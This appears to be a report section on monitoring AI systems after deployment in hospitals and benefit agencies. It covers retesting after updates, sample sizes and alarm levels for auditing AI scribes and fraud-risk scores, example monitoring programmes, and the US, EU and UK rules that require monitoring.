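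People disagree about when a change is large enough to need a new review. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* proposes a strict standard. Developers would repeat the affected tests after any change to the model, instructions, guidance or target population, and a partial retest would be acceptable only when the change is isolated and cannot alter clinical decisions. This is safe, but it could delay useful corrections, and a vendor facing weeks of tests may leave a known fault in place.

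Abraham and Bucknall propose that a supplier's response to a change should depend on the change's effect. The supplier would log and disclose any change to a component, update the documentation if the system's behaviour shifted beyond a set threshold, and repeat the full evaluation if its abilities or refusals changed substantially. They acknowledge that suppliers could tune their systems to pass the chosen tests while behaviour drifted in areas the tests don't cover.

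The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much review it needs. Ren's rewritten instructions changed how the assistant handled nearly a third of questions. Moving a sepsis score's alert threshold means editing one number, but it changes which patients a nurse goes to see. It makes more sense to rerun the tests after every change and base the amount of further review on the results, provided the pass limits apply to the errors that matter. In Shi and colleagues' test, the April 2025 version of GPT-4 would have passed a limit on overall agreement, even though it missed twice as many events as the first version.

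The limits should also apply to the total change since approval. If a plan allows each update to lose up to two points of sensitivity, four updates that each lose 1.5 points will all pass. A score that the regulator approved at 80% sensitivity will then catch 74% of cases.

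## Setting up a monitoring programme

A limit on total decline works only if somebody keeps measuring, and in many hospitals that is nobody's job. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts. Nearly all knew that models can get worse, but most described occasional checks that no one was clearly responsible for. One recalled a laboratory system that had generated wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

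A monitoring programme sets out in advance what to check, how often, and who must act. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the plan before the system goes live, including the conditions for restoring an earlier version or retiring the system.

### Listing the systems and ranking them by harm

The organisation first lists every AI system it uses, including tools that a single department bought and features that arrive in updates to its records software. Each entry gives the system's purpose, version and vendor, the number of people it affects, and what staff do with its output.

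It then ranks the systems by how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, how many people it could affect, and how likely anyone is to notice in time. A missed sepsis case can kill within hours, so a sepsis score belongs near the top. So does a fraud-risk score, because a wrong finding can cost a family its income and may take years to reverse. *AI Monitoring*, guidance from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, recommends checking systems in the higher-risk tiers more often and against more measures.

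The rank depends on how staff use the software. A model that predicts missed appointments does little harm if clerks use it to decide whom to phone. If they use it to double-book patients with high scores, those patients will wait longer whenever everyone turns up, and any bias in the model will make some groups wait more than others.

A hospital may have dozens of tools that run on language models. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring these tools by the abilities they share instead of one task at a time, so that a single set of checks might cover every tool that summarises records. This would save work, but a summary for a surgeon and one for a billing clerk can fail in different ways. Under the proposal, some high-risk uses would still need their own checks.

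### Choosing a few measures

Each measure should be able to change a decision. IHI describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUROC met the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged did not return. A team that received ten alerts a week and saw only one or two of those patients return would soon ignore the alerts, unless nurses were preventing the other readmissions. Positive predictive value was the more useful measure for this model.

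Staff at the University of California, San Francisco, searched published studies for possible measures of AI scribes, according to the university's *IMPACC Monitoring*. They then used a quick consensus process to pick a small set covering immediate priorities such as safety, equity and effects on work.

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Stanford Health Care checks whether a system is running properly, is accurate, and still benefits patients and clinicians. For a sepsis score, a hospital could track the share of patients who received a score, the score's sensitivity, and the time from alert to antibiotics. The first is the easiest to collect and would reveal a broken data feed the same day.

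### How many cases to review

Suppose 5% of a scribe's notes contain a major error, and the hospital wants to know if that rises to 10%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power). The number of notes to review in each period is:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

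The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power, and 0.075 is the average of the two error rates. The hospital needs 435 notes for the baseline and another 435 each time it checks. If the baseline sample contains 22 flawed notes, 37 or more in a later sample would be a significant rise.

The number depends heavily on the size of the change. The last column shows how many notes reviewers would have to read in a simple random sample to detect the same change in a group that makes up 8% of patients.

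| Change in error rate | Cases per period | Total needed to reach that many in an 8% group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 75 | 940 |
| 5% to 10% | 435 | 5,400 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,200 | 28,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 29,000 |

If a group accounts for 8% of a hospital's notes, a random sample would need about 5,400 notes to include 435 from that group, which is more than reviewers will read. The hospital can instead oversample, taking 435 notes from the group and 435 from everyone else, for a total of 870. To calculate an overall rate, it then has to weight the two results by each group's share of all notes. If 10% of the group's notes and 5% of the others are flawed, the unweighted rate is 7.5%, but the true overall rate is 5.4% (0.08 × 10% + 0.92 × 5%).

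Fewer notes are needed if a very large earlier audit has already established the 5% error rate. About 185 per period are then enough to detect a rise to 10%. All these figures assume that errors occur independently, so the notes should come from many doctors.

A small clinic can add up its samples over time. At 50 notes a week, it would reach 435 in about nine weeks. That is too slow to catch a sudden failure, so the clinic also needs quick signals that are easy to collect. Gaube and colleagues suggest watching for clusters of cases in which clinicians overrule the AI, requests for IT help, and changes in how long people take to process its output. They recommend weekly or monthly reviews, with extra reviews after an incident, a sudden shift or a software update.

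### Setting alarm levels

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests, which means deciding beforehand how often they can tolerate false alarms and missed declines in performance.

A hospital that tests 12 measures a month at the 5% significance level will get about seven false alarms a year even if nothing changes (12 × 12 × 0.05 = 7.2). Testing each measure at a stricter level, 5% divided by 12, would keep the chance of any false alarm in a month to about 5%. But the hospital would then have to review about 760 notes per period, instead of 435, to detect the same rise from 5% to 10%.

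A less demanding method is to respond to an alarm by drawing a second, fresh sample. With a firm baseline, a false alarm would have about a one in 20 chance of recurring, so the hospital would investigate seven false alarms a year but act on roughly one every three years. However, a real doubling would trigger both alarms only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), though the hospital would have another chance to detect it in the next period. If an error could kill someone, the hospital should restrict the system after the first alarm and check afterwards.

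Fixed alert limits copied from elsewhere can work badly. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives the example of an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25 or accuracy differs between groups by more than 10%. If a model is 90% accurate for two groups and a hospital checks 50 cases from each per monitoring period, the measured gap would exceed ten percentage points by chance in roughly one period in ten. With 5,000 cases from each group, chance would almost never produce such a gap, but a real difference of nine points would not trigger an alert.

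### Naming who responds and when to stop

Chang and colleagues report that, in a federal survey of US hospitals, 74% of those using predictive AI said more than one person or committee was accountable for evaluating it. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each can assume that another is checking. IHI describes organisations that give every model three owners: a clinician who understands the care involved, a data scientist who can interpret the figures, and an IT professional who runs the software. One of them, or a named manager, needs the authority to switch the system off without waiting for a committee.

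A plan should include steps between doing nothing and stopping altogether. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) suggests pausing a model, then recalibrating it, then retiring it. A hospital can also restrict a tool to the uses where it still works. For example, if an AI scribe starts to fail on telephone calls, doctors can type those notes themselves and keep using the scribe for face-to-face visits.

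Some events should stop a system regardless of the statistics, such as a missing input that makes every score meaningless. The organisation also needs a way to work without the system, and should practise it, because staff who have not written a full note for a year will be slow at first.

### Working programmes

The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has one of the best-documented programmes. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, 2024) describes how a team there monitors Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day.

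Four team members take turns monitoring the model for a month each. The person on duty opens a dashboard every Monday and Thursday and compares the past two weeks' predictions and inputs with the training data. A check usually takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. The routine work therefore takes at most about 17 hours a year, though the team spent six months building the dashboard.

The dashboard colours an input red if it has shifted significantly at the 5% level. Some inputs will turn red by chance, so the dashboard also ranks inputs by importance to the model. Faust notes that one analyst may dismiss a 5% shift that another considers urgent. The team discussed such cases by email, because a separate limit for every input would have been impractical.

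The team uses four colours to tell clinicians about the tool's status. Blue means that the model is working normally, and green means that the screen has had a minor change. Yellow means that performance may be worse, for example because the scores are a day old, and that clinicians should decide whether to use them. Red means that clinicians should not use the tool until the team has fixed it.

Nearly all of the 14 problems in a published sample from the team's log involved the servers, databases or data feeds around the model. The main exception was an apparent gradual fall in troponin tests. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model.

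The programme's main weakness is that it does not measure accuracy, so it cannot detect concept drift if the inputs and predictions look normal. The team had planned to collect data on which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority. Faust reports that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day and calls this functionally small. If the figure is in percentage points, the rise would be about 3.7 points over two years, which could matter for a model that gives most patients a probability near zero.

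Vendors also run monitoring programmes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical, a records software company, monitors its AI scribe. Twenty clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, and the company tested seven versions of the scribe against them. The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Nearly all of the gain came when the company switched to newer language models, while rewriting the instructions had made little difference.

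The company also collected 107 comments from users over three months. One clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Engineers traced this to vague instructions about who was speaking. They rewrote the instructions and changed the speech recognition software, and such complaints fell. The share of all comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30% over the same period. This is encouraging, but users chose when to comment, and some may have stopped reporting familiar faults. Several of the researchers work for the company.

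### Proposals and pilots

MedLog, a standard proposed by Noori and colleagues for recording every use of a medical AI system, is further from routine use. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model and its version, the user, the patient or claim, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, the outcome, and any feedback. Staff can add the outcome months later.

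In the Bern intensive care pilot, a log of alarms led to a change. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the log confirmed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside. The hospital stopped sending those alarms. In San Diego, a language model answered questions about sepsis care for quality reports. The log showed that its repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but for 36.6% of the patients checked, it gave conflicting answers at least once about whether the patient had already left hospital.

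In the Mount Sinai pilot, logging produced 2.9 million records in eight months, and such records can reveal patients' illnesses and clinicians' habits. Noori and colleagues suggest storing links to clinical data instead of copies, and keeping full details only during pilots, after major updates or for a sample of cases. A hospital can adopt the log on its own, but comparing hospitals would require vendors to use the same format.

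Stanford's radiology proposal uses five extra models to check a brain-bleed detector. It needs no access to the detector's inner workings, so it could also suit hospitals that buy closed commercial products. Fang and colleagues have tested the method on past scans, but those tests do not show that it works as a continuing programme.

For benefits, the most detailed guidance comes from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. The *Use Case Best Practice Guide* from the Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid covers software that helps people enrol in Medicaid. Under new work requirements, states will have to check many people's eligibility more often, and eligible people could lose coverage because of a missing form.

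Under the guide, developers would run counterfactual tests for characteristics such as language, age and disability. State agencies would then track how many real applicants in each group finish the form, give up, need human help or fail a document check. Agencies would watch these figures especially closely after a policy change. The guide also lists false denials as a measure and rules out automatic denials without human review.

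These are good measures, because an applicant who gives up leaves no denial to appeal. The guide advises agencies to set thresholds in advance, but its list of fairness measures suggests no values. It also doesn't report what any state has done. A state that adopted the guide would still have to work out its own sample sizes and decide how large a gap between groups should trigger action.

### How common monitoring is

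Research on monitoring consists mostly of ideas and simulations. In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues searched for publications up to November 2023 that gave specific methods. They found 39, of which only nine described methods tested or used in a clinic. Three covered fairness, and there was one official guideline, which offered little practical detail. More hospitals have since published their methods, but there are still few tested examples to copy. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch.

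Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% said they had checked at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals differed widely in whether they had checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a larger system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
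| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

These figures are probably optimistic. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, usually through the person in charge of IT, and a single check after launch could count as monitoring. The survey covered predictive models, so it does not show how many hospitals audit AI scribes. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured programme at any of their interviewees' institutions, but they did not choose a representative sample.

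Money and expertise partly explain the gap. In an earlier survey of more than 2,400 hospitals, reported by Healthcare Dive, those with the skills to build their own models were more likely to evaluate them locally. Yet a small hospital that buys all its software may need local checks most, because its patients may differ most from those in the training data.

There seems to be no comparable national survey of benefit agencies. An agency could not run a monitoring programme, however good the guidance, if it were as short of expert staff as Michigan's or Arkansas's was.

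### Dividing the cost and the work

The number of notes needed to detect a change hardly depends on the size of the organisation, so monitoring takes much less staff time per patient at a large one. Reviewing 435 notes at ten minutes each takes about 73 hours. If a large hospital's scribe writes 30,000 notes a quarter, a rise in major errors from 5% to 10% adds 1,500 flawed notes, and the review takes about three minutes for each additional flawed note. At a practice with 1,500 notes a quarter, the same rise adds 75, and the review takes nearly an hour for each.

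A small practice may find it worthwhile to monitor alone if the errors are dangerous, but it would usually do better to share the work. Several practices using the same AI scribe could pool their samples and share reviewers. They should still check each site's results, because a problem with one clinic's microphones could disappear in the average.

Vendors are best placed to do work that hundreds of clinics would otherwise each have to repeat, such as building a test for the AI. Shah and colleagues' clinicians spent 919 hours on their scoring criteria, which would cost about $92,000 at the roughly $100 an hour implied by the study's figures. After that, testing each new version cost about $3,600 in computing.

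A hospital or agency should draw its own random sample even if the vendor supplies a dashboard. The vendor can't see everything and has a reason to prefer good results. The hospital or agency knows what happened to the patient or claimant, and only its own reviewers can test whether its staff catch errors. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing monitoring tasks explicitly when buying the system. The contract could require notice of every update, error rates by group and version, and access to the logs. The Medicaid guide adds a right to audit the developer and a deadline for responding to incidents.

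Some hospitals may prefer not to monitor their AI systems. Owens and colleagues suggest that institutions can benefit from ignorance, because courts do not always hold them liable for harms they did not know about. Outside pressure could change that. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use that includes monitoring, according to HIT Consultant (2026). A hospital that lacks the staff to monitor a high-risk system at all should consider not using it, because monitoring is part of the cost of using the system.

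### A plan for a scribe and a plan for a fraud-risk score

The scribe plan below is for a hospital with 30,000 notes a quarter, 8% of them from visits with an interpreter. Its two samples would take about 145 hours to review. The fraud plan uses a much smaller monthly sample of findings because it is meant to catch a gross failure quickly. If 2% of findings were normally wrong, a sample of 50 would contain five or more wrong ones by chance in only about one month in 300.

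If the agency has to stop using the score, it should choose claims for review at random, because going back to caseworkers' judgement could bring back an older bias, as Amsterdam's test of its own staff suggests. The limits in both plans are examples, and each organisation should set its own before launch.

| | AI scribe | Fraud-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms | A wrong drug, dose or diagnosis in the record; a missing allergy | Honest people lose money or face needless reviews |
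| Measures | Share of notes with a major invention or omission, with each type also counted separately; share of planted errors that doctors catch | Share of fraud findings that are wrong; needless reviews per 1,000 claimants in each group; fraud among unflagged claims |
| Sample | Each quarter, 435 interpreter visits and 435 others, checked against recordings | Each month, 50 fraud findings that a second investigator decides again without seeing the score; each year, 1,000 random unflagged claims from each main group |
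| Quick checks | Weekly: software version, fixed test recordings, edits to drug lists, complaints | Weekly: number of flags, unanswered letters, appeals, penalty income |
| Alarm | 37 or more flawed notes in either sample, if the baseline was 22; any error that reaches a patient and could cause serious harm | Five or more wrong findings out of 50; one group has over 1.5 times as many needless reviews per 1,000 claimants as another for two quarters |
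| Who responds | A named doctor, with an analyst and the IT lead, within one working day | A named benefits manager, with an investigator and an analyst, within one working day |
| Restrict | Doctors write their own notes for the affected type of visit while reviewers check a fresh sample | The agency suspends new penalties and debt collection and keeps paying claimants during reviews |
| Stop | The fresh sample confirms the rise and the vendor cannot restore a safe version, or a serious error has no known cause | Most of the sampled findings are wrong, or the agency cannot explain or correct the gap between groups |
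| Afterwards | Staff correct notes from the faulty version and tell affected patients | Staff decide past findings again, repay people and correct their records |

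## Meeting legal and regulatory duties to monitor

Few laws would require an organisation to carry out either of the plans above. Most rules in force in December 2026 cover only one type of system or one type of failure. The monitoring duty in the European Union's AI Act goes furthest, but it will not apply to the makers of health and benefits systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

| Rule | Who must do what | Systems | Dates | Failures it could catch |
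|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device reporting | Makers and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | Medical devices | Already in force | Any failure that someone links to an injury |
| FDA draft guidance | Makers should plan how to monitor performance | AI medical devices | Draft since January 2025; not binding | Drift and bias |
| US records certification | Developers describe predictive tools and manage their risks | Predictive tools supplied with certified records software | From January 2025; ends around the turn of the year | Bias and drift, if a buyer uses the information |
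| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act | Providers and insurers with federal health funding look for discrimination and reduce it | Tools that support decisions about patient care | From 1 May 2025 | Bias |
| State insurance laws | Insurers leave medical denials to clinicians; some states also require reviews of the software | AI used in coverage decisions | From 2025 in California, Texas and Maryland | Wrong denials; drift where the law requires reviews |
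| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Makers collect and analyse performance data | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for benefits; 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Bias and drift; hallucination if the text generator is high-risk |
| British device regulations | Makers monitor devices and report serious incidents | Medical devices, including many scribes | From 16 June 2025 | Drift and hallucination |
| NHS England guidance | NHS organisations assess scribes and keep checking them | AI scribes | From April 2025 | Hallucination and omission |
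| UK transparency records | Central government bodies publish a description of each tool | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public | Mandatory since 2024 | None directly |

### The boundary of device law

The FDA can regulate software only if it is a medical device. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress has excluded from that category software that supports a health facility's administration or serves as a patient record. The statute's examples of administrative support include processing claims and determining eligibility for health benefits, so the FDA cannot regulate most prior authorization tools. It generally cannot regulate an AI scribe that only drafts notes either, although it might be able to regulate a version that also suggested a diagnosis.

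Decision support is harder to classify. Congress excluded some tools that advise a health professional, provided the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that recommends an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind it might qualify for the exclusion, but software that produces an unexplained risk score probably would not.

As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. The systems most prone to hallucination, such as AI scribes and tools that summarize records, therefore operate largely without FDA oversight, even though a wrong dose in a note can injure a patient as easily as a missed finding on a scan.

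### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days. The FDA can set monitoring conditions for an individual device, but no general rule requires anyone to keep measuring an AI device's accuracy.

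The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, advises that makers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The guidance was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not be binding, but makers have a reason to follow it because the FDA also reviews their products.

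The FDA has so far only asked questions about how to monitor generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper whose monitoring ideas include repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Together, these could catch both hallucination and drift. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product launches in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes that the FDA has been reluctant to make that trade in practice, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

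The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper sets no policy and does not address the agency's powers. Congress has separately told the agency to report on whether it needs new authority to oversee AI devices after launch. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a non-profit, is looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use. ECRI's chief also urged buyers to decide in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

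### The end of a disclosure rule

Since January 2025, developers of certified records software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. For example, a hospital could use this information to check whether a sepsis model's training data included many patients like its own. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

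The federal health technology office, ONC, is now ending these requirements. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October, takes effect on 27 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. As of early December, developers must still give their customers the information.

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. This is plausible if it means that few doctors consult a list of 31 items while treating a patient. But the list is more useful to people who buy and monitor software, and clinical utility is a poor measure of its value to them. ONC also wants to cut costs. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports expected savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14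 certification criteria, so it does not measure the cost of the AI disclosures alone.

Even before its repeal, the rule did not require hospitals to read the information or test the tool, and it did not cover products that a hospital bought separately from its records software. A hospital can still ask for the same 31 items in its contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist on them.

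### The ban on discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals and many insurers. Under a 2024 regulation (45 CFR 92.210), these organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify patient-care decision tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The regulation covers simple formulas and paper flowcharts as well as AI.

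The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, but a biased tool may use none of these characteristics. The algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs by predicting their spending did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to it, but a hospital that only looked for tools with race as an input would not have found it. Comparing the health of patients with the same risk score revealed the problem, but the regulation does not explicitly require that comparison.

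Without the disclosure rule, even the narrower search will be harder, because the 31 items included whether a tool used characteristics such as race or sex. Hospitals will have to get this information from vendors another way.

### State laws on denials of care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny or delay care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Texas has barred automated systems from making these decisions, even in part, since September 2025. Insurers there can still use AI for administrative work and fraud detection. States are changing these laws quickly, so an insurer should check the current law in each state where it operates.

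As with signed notes, a rule requiring a human to make the decision does not ensure that the human checks anything. A doctor who approved 60 software-drafted denials an hour could formally comply with such a rule. Medicare's WISeR pilot has the same weakness.

Duties to review the software are more useful for monitoring. California requires insurers to review their tools' performance and outcomes periodically, and Maryland has required reviews at least quarterly since October 2025. These reviews could catch drift, but probably only if insurers have clinicians re-decide a random sample of cases instead of relying on appeals.

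State insurance laws also leave out many patients. They generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage or to health plans that large employers fund themselves, because federal law governs both.

### The EU's monitoring duty and its new dates

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its maker, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must follow a written plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and controls on bias. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or to reduce or reclaim them, so many fraud-risk scores probably count as high-risk. They also include systems that set health insurance prices or triage emergency patients, and AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.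 An AI scribe that only writes notes would usually fall outside these groups.

These rules were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for benefits, insurance pricing and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. In practice, this also delays the monitoring duty in Article 72. The amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the section that defines them.

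The Act will apply to systems already on the market at the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A pricing model that a private insurer starts using in November 2027 and never redesigns could become steadily less accurate as the insurer's customers change, yet never come under Article 72, because this drift doesn't change its design. A benefit agency's model launched on the same day would have to comply by August 2030.

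The amendment also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline. Makers will be able to fit their monitoring plans to their own products, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare.

Organisations that use a high-risk system will also have to monitor it according to the maker's instructions, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the maker about serious incidents. The amendment gives them a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help hospitals that have been unable to compare error rates between groups.

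How the AI Act applies to medical devices could change again. EU device law has already required makers to monitor products on the market since 2021, and a European Commission (2025) proposal to revise that law would also alter the AI Act's list of product laws. If legislators moved devices to the list's other section, as they did with machinery in July, Article 72 would no longer apply to them directly. The doctors' organisation CPME (2026) and the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) want the AI Act to keep applying to devices as it does now.

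### Scribes and public records in the UK

A scribe that is not a medical device in the United States may well be one in England. NHS England's guidance of April 2025 treats software that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, as likely to be a medical device. Such software needs at least Class I status, the lowest risk class, for which the maker normally declares its own compliance. NHS organisations should appoint a clinical safety officer, record the hazards and how they will control them, and keep checking the scribe after launch. These checks could catch hallucinations and omissions, but the guidance sets no sample size or maximum error rate.

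Because these scribes count as devices, their makers are also subject to regulations that took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. Makers must have a plan for monitoring each device and must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

Public benefits software comes under a different rule, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is government policy rather than statute. It requires central government departments, and national bodies that deal directly with the public, to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about people. The record covers the tool's purpose, data, performance and risks. Local councils and NHS hospitals can publish records but do not have to.

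Outsiders can use a record to spot missing tests, but the record does not require a department to run them. Departments can also withhold details, as the Department for Work and Pensions did in its record for the Universal Credit advances model. The department's separate fairness assessment was far more informative because it compared results between groups.

### Why makers and incident reports miss failures

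Most monitoring duties fall on makers, but makers often lack the data they need. A company that sells a brain-bleed detector may know what its software reported for every scan but not the patient's final diagnosis. The hospital knows the diagnosis but often cannot examine how the product works. Article 72 allows makers to use data from hospitals and agencies but does not create a general duty for them to supply outcomes for every case, so makers will have to obtain much of the missing data through contracts.

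People can report an incident as AI-related only if they recognise that AI was involved. A nurse who notices the wrong drug in a patient's record may report a documentation error without mentioning the AI scribe that drafted the note two weeks earlier. Hospitals could improve these reports by asking on the form whether AI contributed and, if so, which product and version. FDA advisers suggested in 2024 that generative AI devices might need a central database of errors and regular reviews of chat transcripts, according to RAPS, a regulatory affairs society.

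Better reporting forms would still miss most drift and bias, because neither is visible in a single case. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and its model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. The model now misses 28 cases instead of 20, but each of the 28 looks like the misses staff have always seen. Similarly, a missed heart attack in one woman does not show that a model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The EU's definition of a serious incident is unusually broad and includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count, but someone would still have to compare the groups to discover it.

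### Whether monitoring should be compulsory

Fang and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. They write that hospitals cannot do all the monitoring themselves and that vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, so an independent body such as the American College of Radiology could oversee the monitoring. Fang and colleagues developed a monitoring method and would gain from such a rule, but the federal survey of US hospitals supports their concern that voluntary monitoring is inconsistent.

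The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to apply any new standards only to AI medical devices, not to administrative software or exempt decision support. The association warned that wider rules could divert attention from tools used directly in diagnosis and treatment, and said monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive". It also said hospitals differ in what they can manage.

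Cost is the association's strongest argument. A binding duty would burden small practices most, because a small practice has to review about as many notes as a large hospital. Some would probably stop using their scribes, and their doctors would go back to writing notes in the evening.

Business groups are more concerned about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports oversight that depends on how independently a device acts and how much harm an error could do. But it warns that a poorly calibrated framework could discourage investment and keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber's members include device makers, who would bear much of the cost of oversight, but delay can also harm patients. If a sepsis alert prevents deaths, more patients will die if it is delayed by paperwork that does not make it safer.

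A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring vendors to run the expensive tests and small clinics only to report outcomes and serious errors. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) argues that monitoring duties could benefit both patients and developers, but only if they are properly enforced and funded. Otherwise, a vendor could comply by writing a plan that nobody carries out.

The case for exempting administrative software is weaker. An AI scribe that omits a penicillin allergy, or a claims tool that wrongly denies cancer treatment, can do more harm than many devices the FDA regulates. Duties based on possible harm would cover both and could still exempt software that only books appointments.
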